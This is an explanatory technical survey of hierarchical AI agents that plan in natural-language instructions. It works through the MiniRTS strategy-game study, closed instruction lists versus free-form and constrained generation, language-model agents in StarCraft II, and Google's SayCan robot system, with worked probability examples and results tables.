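# Fixed lists of instructions and freely written language as the plans of hierarchical agents

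## Agents that plan in sentences

A hierarchical agent has two levels. The upper level, called the planner, decides what to do next, and the lower level, called the executor, works out how to do it. Engineers build robots, game-playing programs and simulated household assistants this way, mostly because a long task is hard to learn as a single sequence of small actions. In one family of these agents, the planner gives the executor an instruction in the form of an ordinary sentence. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, call such an agent a latent language policy. The sentence is "latent" because it sits inside the agent, between what the agent observes and what it does.

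Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, recruited pairs of people to play a strategy game against a computer opponent. One person typed instructions but could not act in the game. The other controlled the units and was told to follow the instructions rather than try to win. The instruction "build 3 archers" appears 77 times in the records. An agent trained on these games divides the work in the same way. Its planner takes in the state of the game and issues an instruction such as "build 3 archers". Its executor then has to work out the steps that the instruction leaves out. It has to pick out the workshop (the only building that produces archers), select "train unit" from seven kinds of action, select "archer" from the unit types, and repeat until there are three. If there is no workshop, a peasant has to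 build one first.

### One policy made of two

Write o for the observation, m for the instruction and a for the action. The agent as a whole then has this policy:

π(a | o) = Σₘ I(m | o) · E(a | m, o)

I(m | o) is the probability that the planner issues instruction m when the observation is o. E(a | m, o) is the probability that the executor takes action a given m and o. The executor needs the observation as well as the instruction because "build 3 archers" calls for different actions depending on where the workshop stands. The sum runs over every instruction the planner could have issued.

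Suppose the planner gives "build 3 archers" a probability of 0.6 and "attack" 0.4, and the executor starts training an archer with probability 0.9 under the first instruction and 0.05 under the second. The agent then starts training an archer with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. In play, the agent samples an instruction and then an action, without computing this sum.

In the simple signalling game that Jacob and colleagues analyse, the reward depends on the observation and the action but not on the message. Training on reward alone therefore does nothing to preserve the dictionary meanings of words. This can lead to semantic drift, in which messages stay well formed but come to be used differently.

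Current robots have the same structure. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) write the sum as an integral over instructions and also give the planner the user's overall task as input. Their executor is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes images and a text command and outputs robot actions. On simulated tabletop tasks that chain several skills, this executor succeeded 25% of the time when given the whole task as its command. Adding a plain planner raised that to 41%, and the best configuration, which used some contact information from the simulator, reached 67%. On short tasks, success was just under 70% with or without the plain planner.

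An instruction usually outlasts a single action, so the designer also has to decide when to query the planner again. In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019), the executor runs for five steps per instruction. In the strategy-game agent, a small yes-or-no classifier runs at every time step, and the planner issues a new sentence only on a yes. The 2026 robot study compared a fixed timer, a detector that judges whether the robot has completed the instruction, and the planner's forecast of how long execution will take. The detector did best and the forecasts did worst, probably because the executor's running time varies too much between attempts. For a timer, the study recommends four to eight seconds. The choice can change the outcome, because if control returns to the planner after the first of three archers, the planner has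 to order two more or the army stays at one.

### Why sentences

There are two older alternatives to writing plans in language. One is the macro-action, a routine that a programmer writes in advance. Hu, Gong and colleagues object that macro-actions take a lot of expertise to design and typically fall short of strong human play, because the space of strategies is unbounded. The other is to let the agent learn its own codes, which are unnamed numbers or vectors, from reward on the final task. Nobody has to design these codes by hand, but the hierarchy can collapse until it amounts to a single action. Jiang and colleagues make much the same two criticisms.

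The case for language as an alternative to fixed lists of instructions goes back to Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*. In one of their tests, which didn't involve planning, a system saw four pictures that all fitted some concept, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and had to judge whether a fifth fitted too. The system searched for an English description that a pretrained interpreter could apply, rather than tuning numerical parameters to the four examples. It got 70% of the test cases right, against 64% for the best alternatives. They argued that hand-written primitives are compact but someone has to engineer them, while numerical parameters can be learned but have little structure. Natural language already has structure, and there are enough captions and other annotated text to learn its meaning from.

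But sentences can't describe every behaviour precisely. *From LLMs to Actions* (2024), a robotics paper, gives the example of a dance, which is hard to write out as step-by-step instructions. It replaces the sentence with a learned vector that a language model passes to the executor, and this beat plain-language interfaces on two simulated benchmarks. The system still draws on language, because one term in the training objective keeps the vector close to the encoding of a text description of the goal. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, compares interfaces by what each is useful for: skill names invoke predefined behaviours, language lets people make corrections, and learned features let both levels train together.

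### A list or a vocabulary

Once the message is a sentence, the planner can get it in two ways. A closed inventory is a finite list of N instructions that someone has fixed before the agent acts. In the strategy game, the planner encodes the situation as a vector h and each stored sentence as a vector vᵢ, takes the dot product of the two as a score, and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax:

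I(mᵢ | o) = exp(vᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · h)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the N results add up to one. A sentence that is not on the list has probability zero, even when it would be the best instruction.

Free-form generation produces the instruction word by word. The probability of a sentence with words w₁ to w_T is then a product of next-word probabilities, the standard factorisation for language models:

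I(m | o) = P(w₁ | o) · P(w₂ | o, w₁) · … · P(w_T | o, w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

The last "word" is a marker that ends the sentence. If "build" has probability 0.5, "3" after it 0.2, "archers" after that 0.3 and the end marker 0.9, the whole instruction has probability 0.027. Since every word in the vocabulary normally gets some probability at every position, the planner can produce sentences that no one wrote before, including ungrammatical ones such as "build 3 3 the". Jacob and colleagues restricted their planner to 500 well-formed sentences because they wanted to study changes of meaning without interference from broken grammar.

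A list of every possible order grows with the product of the number of options for each part, while a vocabulary grows with their sum. The strategy game has 7 types of army unit. If an order like "build 3 archers and send them to the north mine" can use any unit type, any number from 1 to 10 and any of, say, 8 named places, the list needs 7 × 10 × 8 = 560 sentences. A vocabulary needs 7 + 10 + 8 = 25 entries for the parts that vary, plus a few fixed words. An eighth unit type would add 80 sentences to the list and one word to the vocabulary. Covering every pair of orders joined by "then" would take 313,600 sentences in the list but only one more word, "then", in the vocabulary.

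The number of possible instructions grows quickly in real instruction languages. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) defines a toy English of about thirty words for a grid world of doors, balls, boxes and keys. Two articles, seven colour options (six colours or none) and five location options give 70 descriptions for each kind of object. Combining these with the commands "go to", "pick up", "open" and "put next to" gives 59,360 clauses. A unit is one clause or two joined by "and", which makes about 3.5 billion units. An instruction is one unit or two ordered by "then" or "after", which brings the total to 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions.

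A planner needs fewer instructions than that number suggests. Jiang and colleagues note that many sentences in such a space give the same instruction with different synonyms or grammar, and their planner worked with 80 instructions in one environment and 240 in another. They also found it hard to use reinforcement learning to train a planner to generate coherent sentences. But a short list leaves some instructions out. The 100 most common instructions in the strategy-game records include "Build 3 archers" and "Build 2 catapults" but not "Build 3 catapults".

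### Designs in between

A template fixes the structure of a sentence and leaves slots for some of the words. *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Xiong and Socher, 2017) uses two-word instructions in the block-building game Minecraft. Four skills (find, get, put, stack) and six colours make 24 tasks. The planner has one distribution over skills and another over items, and the probability of an instruction is the product of the two. This takes little computation, but neither choice depends on the other. A planner that should choose "get blue" half the time and "find red" the other half has to give each word a probability of one half, so it issues "get red" a quarter of the time. A word-by-word planner avoids this because its second word depends on its first. Templates are still used with large models. In *Agentic Robot* (2025), a general-purpose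 model writes the steps, and its prompt contains the full library of permitted action types.

Projection lets the planner write freely and then replaces each step with the most similar instruction on a permitted list. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, measure similarity by the cosine between sentence vectors. Projection might turn "train a trio of bowmen" into "build 3 archers", as intended, but the nearest permitted sentence can also be the wrong one. Huang and colleagues report that projection made plans more executable, meaning that the environment could parse and run them, but somewhat less correct.

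Restricted decoding applies earlier, while the model is generating word by word, and blocks every word that cannot lead to a permitted sentence. It is not equivalent to scoring the whole list with the language model, which is how the robot system SayCan selects its skills according to *Grounded Decoding* (2023). *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a shopper wants soccer shoes and the permitted list contains "soccer gloves", "used shirts" and "used soccer shoes". The model gives the used shoes probability 0.324 and the gloves 0.06, so scoring the list favours the shoes by more than five to one. Under restricted decoding, the model starts with "soccer" 60% of the time, on the way to "soccer shoes", which is not on the list. The only permitted continuation is "gloves", so the model produces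 the gloves 60% of the time and the used shoes 36%.

The permitted set can also change with the situation. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) restrict a household agent to words that extend an action whose preconditions currently hold, so it cannot write "grab milk" while the fridge is shut. Every finished plan is executable according to the agent's model of the house, but it may still miss the goal. In one of their two test environments, the agent solved under a third of tasks with restriction alone and over 95% when it also searched over alternative plans. Restriction can also do harm. In *ORDER* (2026), a benchmark for robot planning, enforcing a full grammar at every word produced plans that compiled but had the wrong content, and fixing only the opening of the output worked better.

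How the executor encodes instructions is a separate choice from what the planner can produce. Hu, Gong and colleagues tried three encodings. A one-hot encoding gives each stored sentence its own vector, so "build 3 archers" has no more in common with "build 2 archers" than with "retreat". A bag of words adds up word vectors and loses their order, so it cannot distinguish "attack the dragon with the archer" from "attack the archer with the dragon". A recurrent network processes the words in sequence, so it captures both the shared words and their order. An executor with a recurrent network can therefore exploit the shared parts of sentences even when the planner only picks from a list, as in the agent of Jiang and colleagues. They found that one-hot codes held up with few instructions and fell behind as the number rose. Pairing a one-hot executor with a planner that writes new sentences makes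 little sense, because the executor would encode every new sentence as "unknown".

### Readable is not the same as faithful

Four questions help in assessing a design. Which instructions can the planner give? How does the agent respond to familiar words in combinations it did not see in training? Do words keep their meaning once training rewards winning rather than following instructions? What can a person who reads the plan rely on? It is easy to overestimate the answer to this last question.

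*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either without the other. In a two-level agent, a plan is readable if a person understands it, and faithful if the executor does what the instruction says because of the instruction.

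The factorisation shows how an agent's instructions can have no effect on its actions. If the executor has learned to ignore its instructions, E(a | m, o) is the same for every m and can be written E(a | o). This term then moves outside the sum, the planner's probabilities add up to one, and π(a | o) = E(a | o). The planner could issue any instruction, in perfect English, without changing how the agent plays. The instruction "build 3 archers" will still look accurate if the executor builds archers in that position anyway.

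This is hard to check in language models generally. Their decision process is not directly observable, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can vary across tasks and models. A two-level agent is easier to check in one respect, because the instruction is a real input to the executor. A tester can hold the observation fixed, change "archers" to "dragons", and see what the workshop produces, although this does not reveal why the planner chose archers.

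## A strategy game where the planner chooses from a list or writes its own instruction

"Build 3 archers" comes from MiniRTS, a small real-time strategy game that Hu and colleagues adapted for their 2019 study of plans in language. They trained four planners on the same games played by humans. Three of the planners pick a sentence from a list, and the fourth can write its own. The published comparison scores the fourth planner on the same list as the other three, so it is a less direct test of fixed lists against free-form generation than it appears.

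### The game and the people who played it

The map is a grid of 32 by 32 cells of grass and water. Each side mines minerals, puts up buildings, trains an army and tries to destroy the other side's town hall. Spearmen beat cavalry, cavalry beat swordsmen, and swordsmen beat spearmen. Dragons fly over water, and only archers and guard towers can hit them. Players can't see parts of the map where they have no units, so they need a scout to find out what the opponent is training. Even a scout may not be enough, since an enemy workshop could be meant for archers, dragons or catapults. Every unit and building takes its own order, and Jacob and colleagues put the number of distinct actions available in a single turn at up to 10²⁴.

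In the human pairs, the player who typed the instructions could pause the game to think and could warn a partner who strayed from them, and the partner could ask for clarification. Newcomers first practised by following a bot's instructions while a script checked, for example, that they built a barrack when told to. Anyone who still fell short of the standard after five games was excluded. The pairs faced scripted opponents with six strategies, from massing one type of unit to rushing with peasants, and didn't know beforehand which they would meet. They won 58.6% of their games.

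The records contain 5,392 games and 76,045 instructions, of which 50,669 are unique. An average game took 16 minutes and 14 instructions, with about seven low-level actions per instruction. The published average of 9.54 words per instruction seems to be the total word count divided by the number of unique instructions. Over all instructions, the average is about 6.4. Some instructions were clearly typed in a hurry, such as "Fight u peaas." Others need some logic or context, such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" and "If attacked retreat south".

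A list of a few hundred sentences covers only a minority of the instructions people typed. Hu and colleagues print the 100 most frequent instructions with their counts, which add up to about 9,800, or 13% of the total. The hundredth occurs 41 times, so the next 400 can add at most 16,400. The longest list in the study, with 500 sentences, therefore matches at most 35% of the total. It probably misses a smaller share of the distinct orders, because people phrase the same order in many ways. For example, "Build a dragon", "Make a dragon", "Build dragon", "Create a dragon" and "Make dragon" are five separate entries in the top 100.

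### Five instructions at a time

People often give a new instruction while an old one still applies. A peasant with orders to keep scouting should go on scouting when the next sentence is "build 3 archers", which concerns the workshop. The executor therefore takes in the last five instructions and weights them separately for each unit. It encodes each instruction as a vector eᵢ, which also carries the instruction's age and its place in the sequence. The match between this vector and the unit's own features, computed as a dot product, gives a weight αᵢ. The unit then gets the weighted sum:

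r(unit) = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + α₃e₃ + α₄e₄ + α₅e₅

If training has worked, the executor gives most weight to the older instruction when controlling the scouting peasant and to the newer one when controlling the workshop. When the executor received only the latest instruction, the agent's win rate fell from 57.9% to 52.9%.

From this sum, the unit's features and a summary of the game, one classifier picks a type of action and a second one picks the target, such as an enemy to attack or a place to move to. Another classifier, with a yes-or-no output, judges whether all the units should simply carry on. The training loss for one recorded moment is:

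L = −log P(c) − (1 − c) · Σᵤ log P(aᵤ)

Here c is 1 if the human player left every unit doing what it was doing, and 0 otherwise. The human's action for unit u is aᵤ. When c is 1, the second term vanishes, and the executor learns only that nothing should change. When c is 0, it also learns what each unit should do. This training is pure imitation and doesn't take winning into account. Jacob and colleagues later trained the same kind of agent on wins and losses.

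### What each planner can learn from

The planner's loss has the same form, with a term for language in place of the actions:

L = −log P(c) − (1 − c) · L_lang

This time c is 1 when the human issued no new instruction. The planner also gets the time since its last instruction and a running average of the enemy units seen so far, because the enemy may be out of sight when the planner decides. The four planners differ in how they compute L_lang.

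The one-hot planner has a separate output for each of the N sentences on its list. L_lang is the negative log of the probability the planner gives to the sentence the human typed. If that sentence isn't on the list, L_lang is zero, and the planner doesn't learn from it which instruction to choose. Even with 500 sentences on the list, this happens for at least 65% of the human instructions.

Two other selectors, one with a bag of words and one with a recurrent network (RNN), build a sentence's vector out of its words. They can encode any sentence, so they can also train on sentences that are not on the list. For each training example, the candidates are the N listed sentences and M more drawn at random from the records, and the human's own sentence is always among them. The planner has to pick it out:

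L_lang = −log [ exp(v* · h) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · h) ]

In this formula h is the encoded game situation, v* is the vector of the human's sentence, and the sum runs over all N + M candidates. The random sentences serve as wrong answers, or negatives in machine-learning terms. They replace a comparison with all 40,000 or so unique instructions in the training data, which would take too much computation.

Suppose the human typed a long instruction about sending a catapult to the northern guard tower, and no list contains it. The one-hot planner skips the example. The RNN selector learns from it that this situation goes with words like "catapult" and "tower", which should raise the scores of listed sentences with similar words, though it still can't issue the long instruction in play.

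The RNN generator uses the standard loss for language models, the sum of −log P over each next word of the human's sentence. Training requires no list of instructions and no negative examples.

### The results

In every match, the opponent was an agent with no planner, trained to imitate the human actions directly. The first comparison varies the executor but always uses the same planner, the RNN selector with 500 sentences. A lower negative log-likelihood means the executor predicts the human players' actions better.

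| How the executor encodes instructions | Negative log-likelihood | Win / lose / draw (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 3.15 | 41.2 / 40.7 / 18.1 |
| One-hot | 3.05 | 49.6 / 37.9 / 12.5 |
| Bag of words | 2.89 | 54.2 / 33.9 / 11.9 |
| RNN | 2.88 | 57.9 / 30.5 / 11.7 |

The top row shows the opponent playing a copy of itself, so 41.2% is the win rate for an even match, with 18% of games ending in a draw. Giving instructions as bare codes raises the win rate by about 8 points, and encoding their words raises it by another 5 to 8. Taking word order into account makes almost no difference to the likelihood but raises the win rate by nearly 4 points.

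The second comparison uses the RNN executor throughout and varies the planner and the length of the list. Each cell gives the percentages of wins, losses and draws, with the negative log-likelihood of the human instructions in brackets. The likelihoods are comparable only within a column, since picking the right sentence out of 50 is easier than picking it out of 500.

| Planner | 50 sentences | 250 sentences | 500 sentences |
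|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot selector | 44.6 / 43.4 / 12.0 (0.662) | 49.7 / 35.9 / 14.3 (0.831) | 43.1 / 41.1 / 15.7 (0.911) |
| Bag-of-words selector | 41.3 / 41.2 / 17.5 (0.638) | 51.5 / 33.3 / 15.3 (0.792) | 50.5 / 37.1 / 12.5 (0.869) |
| RNN selector | 47.8 / 36.5 / 15.7 (0.618) | 55.4 / 33.1 / 11.5 (0.764) | 57.9 / 30.5 / 11.7 (0.826) |
| RNN generator | 47.3 / 38.1 / 14.6 (0.638) | 51.1 / 33.7 / 15.2 (0.794) | 54.8 / 33.8 / 11.4 (0.857) |

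Both RNN planners win more each time the list of instructions gets longer. The one-hot planner improves up to 250 sentences, but with 500 it falls back to 43.1% wins against 41.1% losses. It has to learn each sentence from that sentence's own examples, and the less common sentences have few, with only 41 in the whole dataset for the hundredth most common. Hu and colleagues write that every planner with language beat the opponent, but the margin is tiny for the one-hot planner with 500 sentences and the bag-of-words planner with 50.

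They conclude that an agent can handle a large set of instructions because language is compositional, meaning that different instructions share words. I think that's broadly right, but the one-hot planner had a second disadvantage.

It also had far fewer sentences to learn from, because it skipped every instruction that was not on its list. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of shared words from the benefit of the extra training data. Training the RNN selector on listed sentences alone would have separated the two.

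The selector beats the generator at all three list lengths, by 0.5, 4.3 and 3.1 points, and its likelihoods are better too. The study gives margins of error for the likelihoods but not for the win rates. If each pairing had played 1,000 games, a gap of 3.1 points would be about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The selector probably ranks sentences slightly better than the generator, since its loss trains it to do so.

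### A generator confined to the list

To compare the generator's likelihoods with those of the selectors, Hu and colleagues rescaled them over the list:

P_list(m | o) = P(m | o) / Σ P(m′ | o), summing over every m′ on the list

Suppose the generator gives "build 3 archers" a probability of 0.027 and all 500 listed sentences together 0.30. The rescaled probability is 0.027 / 0.30 = 0.09. The other 0.70, which the generator gave to sentences outside the list, drops out of the calculation. This is a fair way to compare how well two models rank the same sentences, but it ignores the generator's ability to write instructions that aren't on the list, which is the only thing it can do that a selector can't.

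In the games that produced the win rates, the generator seems to have chosen its instructions from a list, although it could in principle have written its own. Its win rate rises from 47.3% to 54.8% as the list gets longer, and a planner that writes freely has no use for a list. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer concluded that the generator only ever ranked sentences from the training data. Facebook AI's *Teaching AI to plan using language in a new open-source strategy game* (2019), a blog post by members of the team, describes a planner that can't write original sentences and has to select from human examples.

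Hu and colleagues told the reviewers that the generator wrote well-formed sentences and won at a comparable rate when it used them. They promised to add that win rate and some samples, but the main text of the final version has neither and still leaves novel instructions to future work. The example match in the released code uses the 500-sentence selector. The 54.8% therefore almost certainly comes from ranking a list, and the team didn't publish enough to determine how well the generator plays with instructions it writes itself.

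A comparable win rate would also not show whether the generator's sentences were new, because it could win just as often by reproducing "Build a dragon" and "Attack." word for word. Another NeurIPS reviewer proposed testing this by training the planner on situations that call for "X then Y", "Y then X" and "X then Z", and then putting it in one that calls for "Z then X". The same reviewer asked for the nearest training sentence to be printed beside each generated one, to show how much the planner was copying.

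### Impossible orders

Hu and colleagues watched their agent play and found most of its instructions sensible. The executor often trained the right number of units for an order like "build 3 dragons". But the planner sometimes ordered an attack with units it didn't have, and the executor then played weakly. A fixed list doesn't prevent this, because it contains the same 500 sentences in every situation, including "Attack dragons with archers" when there are no archers.

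The executor also sometimes acted without an instruction, in part because it was copying people who had done the same. Hu and colleagues also count this as a failure to learn how actions depend on instructions. According to the Facebook AI post, understanding an agent's action could be "as simple as reading its internal transcript", but the transcript has no entry for an action that no instruction prompted.

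### Language models in command

Large language models have since made fluent sentences easy to generate, and researchers have used them to direct play in strategy games. *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) returns to MiniRTS. A pretrained language model sends a language-trained executor instructions on which units to build, and later sends a blank instruction that leaves the executor to play on its own. The instructions raised the win rate, but the researchers had designed the prompts around the enemy's true unit types and the table of which unit beats which. The result is therefore better evidence of the executor's ability to follow good instructions than of the model's ability to generate them.

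Most of the later work uses StarCraft II, a commercial game with dozens of unit types. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) lists ten difficulty levels for the game's built-in opponent, which cheats at the top three. In many of these agents, the lower level is ordinary game code rather than a trained network. The language model can reason freely, but it must then name commands that the code recognises, because the code can't interpret unanticipated sentences.

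TextStarCraft II, the first environment of this kind, has a fixed set of actions. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026) keeps that set and adds a memory. Its agent, EpicStar, looks up similar moments in five games won by a rule-based program and reuses the recorded actions. A language model occasionally proposes further actions for situations the memory doesn't cover. With GPT-4-Turbo, EpicStar won 15 of 20 games at level 5, compared with 12 of 20 for the original TextStarCraft II agent using the same model. Wu and Hu took the older figure from the earlier paper and did not rerun that agent.

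With GPT-4o-mini as its model, the full EpicStar agent won 67.5% of its games at level 5 and 30% at level 6. With the language model's proposals switched off, so that it only replayed recorded actions, it won 60% and 17.5%. Most of its strength at level 5 therefore came from actions recorded in the rule-based program's earlier games.

Other agents write their commands as text for a program to parse. The simple baseline in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) produces one or more commands in JSON, a standard data format, in a single step and without checking them before they run. In *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of video games, the model generates five actions at a time, which the game carries out in order. The game pauses while the model generates them. In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026), the agent drafts its actions, a second model predicts their effects in text, and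 the agent revises the draft. This raised win rates by 30%, 15% and 30% at levels 5, 6 and 7.

A NeurIPS reviewer asked why Hu and colleagues used sentences when a program would be just as readable and easier to execute. *InnateCoder* (2025) uses programs in microRTS, another small strategy game. A language model gets the grammar of a small programming language and writes a whole strategy in it. The model can combine commands in new loops, but every command comes from the grammar.

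### A written plan above a list of commands

*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao et al., 2026) combines the two designs. A fast model called JEV picks each command from a list of those currently legal and affordable. Above it, GPT-6 Astra writes a plan about once a minute of game time, with targets for workers and bases, spending priorities and a stance for the army. Game code checks the plan before it takes effect.

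Without the planner, JEV played one game at level 2 and had not won when the 20-minute limit ran out. It never built a second base, which costs 400 minerals. The command to build one appeared on the list only when the player could afford it. JEV kept buying cheaper things and never had more than 335 minerals when it made a choice, so the command never appeared. The lists were accurate, but none included the option JEV needed, which was to stop spending. The SC2Arena baseline could easily have the same problem, since it is prompted only for commands that can run immediately.

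With the planner, the system won all four games at levels 5 to 7, including two at level 7, the hardest level at which the opponent doesn't cheat. It lost a game at level 8, where the opponent has a vision advantage. In one of the level 7 wins, the plan included the sentence "Start the natural around 19 workers before filling army ceilings." The "natural" is the site closest to a player's first base. The code then hid lower-priority purchases from JEV's list until the minerals had built up. JEV chose the new base as soon as it had 400 minerals, but by then it had 22 workers rather than 19.

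JEV receives the plan as text, and the code also uses it to change the list. Ma and colleagues didn't test these two uses separately, so the wins don't show how much the text contributed and how much the spending rules did. The two systems also differed in how they described and executed commands, and they faced different opponents. Still, how the first system failed is clear from its logs, and reserving money directly addresses that failure.

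Speed is a practical reason for the split. GPT-6 took a median of 27.6 seconds to write a plan, and JEV took 0.42 seconds to pick a command. The game keeps running in the meantime, so a planner that wrote out every order would be about half a minute behind. GPT-6 also accounted for $3.56 of the $3.71 average cost of a winning game.

The written plan helped less in small battles, where each unit picks from its own list. Over 105 battles, the share of enemy units destroyed rose from 16.5% to 37.7%, but wins rose only from 3 to 7. Part of the problem was that the units shared one plan but each chose without knowing what the others had chosen. For example, the game rejected 500 healing orders because another unit was already healing the same target. Ma and colleagues propose running the same executor from the same starting conditions with the planner on and off, then testing the spending rules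 and the army's stance one at a time.

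## SayCan: scoring a fixed list of robot skills with a language model

The planner in MiniRTS sometimes ordered an attack with units it didn't have, because its list held the same sentences in every situation. SayCan, a robot system from Google, also works from a fixed list, but at every step it scores each item for how useful it would be and how likely it is to succeed. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presents the system as a way to use the information about household tasks in a language model without letting the model propose things the robot can't do. A language model may respond to a request for help with a spilled drink by suggesting a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot can't operate one.

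### One score for usefulness and one for feasibility

Ahn and colleagues describe 551 skills, covering seven families of action and 17 objects. Each skill has a text label, such as "pick up the sponge", and these labels form the fixed list of instructions. Each skill also has a policy that moves the robot and an affordance score, which estimates the probability that the skill will succeed if the robot starts it now.

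The language model, PaLM, doesn't write the plan. It takes in the user's request and the steps chosen so far, and the system reads off the probability that PaLM gives to each label as the next step. It then multiplies this by the affordance score. For a label ℓ, a request i and a present state s:

score(ℓ) = P(ℓ | i, steps so far) · P(success | s, ℓ)

The product rests on the simplifying assumption that a skill that succeeds advances the task with the probability PaLM gives its label, and that a skill that fails doesn't advance it at all. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, the system adds its label to the plan, and the scoring starts again. The loop ends when "done", which is also on the list, scores highest.

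Suppose a user asks for a sponge while the robot is facing an empty counter. The numbers here are invented:

| Label | Language model | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| go to the trash can | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 |
| done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

PaLM gives "pick up the sponge" the highest probability, but SayCan chooses "find a sponge" because there is nothing to pick up yet. Once the robot has found a sponge, the affordance of picking it up might rise to 0.9. PaLM's probability for "pick up the sponge" should rise too, since "find a sponge" is now part of the plan.

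### Where the affordance scores come from

In principle, the affordance scores come from reinforcement learning. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it completes a skill and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected reward is the probability of success. A value function learns to predict this reward from the camera image and the skill's label.

In the main tests, only the skills for picking things up used a learned value function. Its output was about 0.2 when a pick was impossible and 0.5 when it succeeded, so Ahn and colleagues rescaled it:

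affordance = (v − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), cut off at 0 and 1

An affordance of 0.10, as in the example, corresponds to a raw value of 0.23. The other scores are simpler. Navigation is scored by distance, and the score apparently reaches zero only at 100 metres, so a counter five metres away would score about 0.95. Putting something down always gets 1.0, because PaLM's scores already reflected that this only makes sense after picking something up. "Done" always gets 0.1, so that planning stops when no other skill is feasible. A plan that ends with "done" can therefore mean either that the task is complete or that the robot has no feasible skill left.

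Ahn and colleagues also left some of the listed skills out of the tests, such as knocking objects over, which is rarely part of a longer task, and opening drawers, which the robot couldn't yet do reliably.

### The kitchen tests

The robot received 101 requests in a mock kitchen, where it had learned its skills, and in a real office kitchen. An attempt counted as a success if at least two of three judges said it was. A plan counted as correct if the chosen skills could fulfil the request, even if the robot failed to carry them out.

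| Kind of request | Number | Mock kitchen: planned / executed (%) | Real kitchen: planned / executed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single skill | 15 | 100 / 100 | 93 / 87 |
| Reworded verbs ("restock the rice chips") | 15 | 100 / 93 | 93 / 73 |
| Steps spelled out | 15 | 93 / 87 | 93 / 47 |
| Crowd-sourced requests | 15 | 87 / 87 | 73 / 60 |
| Long tasks | 15 | 73 / 47 | 73 / 47 |
| Reworded nouns ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 67 / 47 | 60 / 40 |
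| Dependent on the robot's current state | 11 | 64 / 55 | 64 / 55 |
| All | 101 | 84 / 74 | 81 / 60 |

Nouns were harder than verbs for the planner, probably because it had to choose among 15 objects and 5 locations but only 6 verbs. On long tasks, its usual mistake was to stop early, for example after bringing one of two objects, even though "done" had a low affordance score. On requests that depended on the robot's state, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot was already holding it, most failures came from wrong affordance scores. Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of all planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance scores.

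SayCan's planning success rate was 3 percentage points lower in the real kitchen than in the mock kitchen, and its execution success rate was 14 points lower. When the request spelled out the steps, planning was equally successful in both kitchens, but execution success fell from 87% in the mock kitchen to 47% in the real one.

The planner also had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple. Ahn and colleagues found that letting PaLM write a short explanation before scoring the list helped, though they published only a few successful examples and no success rate. In one, the request was for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine. PaLM wrote that it would bring the lime soda, and the plan matched that answer. The model could therefore reason in free text, even though the executor still received only listed labels.

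### The gain came from the affordances

Ahn and colleagues also tested two planners without affordance scores. One scored the same list using only PaLM's probabilities. The other had PaLM write each step freely, then matched it to a skill on the list.

| Planner | Correct plans out of 101 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the list, with affordances | 85 | 84% |
| Writes freely, then projects | 75 | 74% |
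| Scores the list, without affordances | 68 | 67% |

(The counts follow from the published percentages for each kind of request.)

Scoring the list without affordances produced 7 fewer correct plans out of 101 than writing freely. That gap could easily be chance, and Ahn and colleagues say that the two performed similarly. Adding affordances to the list produced 17 more correct plans, which is much less likely to be chance. The improvement therefore came from the affordances and not from the list alone.

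The results by type of request support this. For the 11 requests that depended on the robot's state, the list-scoring planner got 2 right without affordances and 7 with them. For the 15 requests that spelled out the steps, it got 14 right either way. In these results, affordances roughly halved the failure rate, from 33% to 16%, although the paper's introduction says they nearly doubled performance.

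The list does make affordances easy to use, because the planner scores every skill and can multiply each score by the skill's chance of success. A planner that writes one sentence instead has no scores for the alternatives, so it has no runner-up if the skill matched to that sentence is impossible. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the projection method can't be combined with affordance scores. I think that's too strong, because a planner could write ten candidate sentences, project each one and weight the results by their affordances. Their experiment didn't test this, so it doesn't show that a planner needs a closed list to benefit from affordances.

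The language model also affected performance. Without it, the robot's policy completed none of the 101 tasks when given the whole request, and 9, all of them single skills, when given the most similar known command. With FLAN, a smaller language model, in place of PaLM, the full system planned 70% of the tasks correctly and executed 61%.

### What the list costs

SayCan has to score every label at every step. With all 551 skills, a nine-step plan would take about 5,000 scores.

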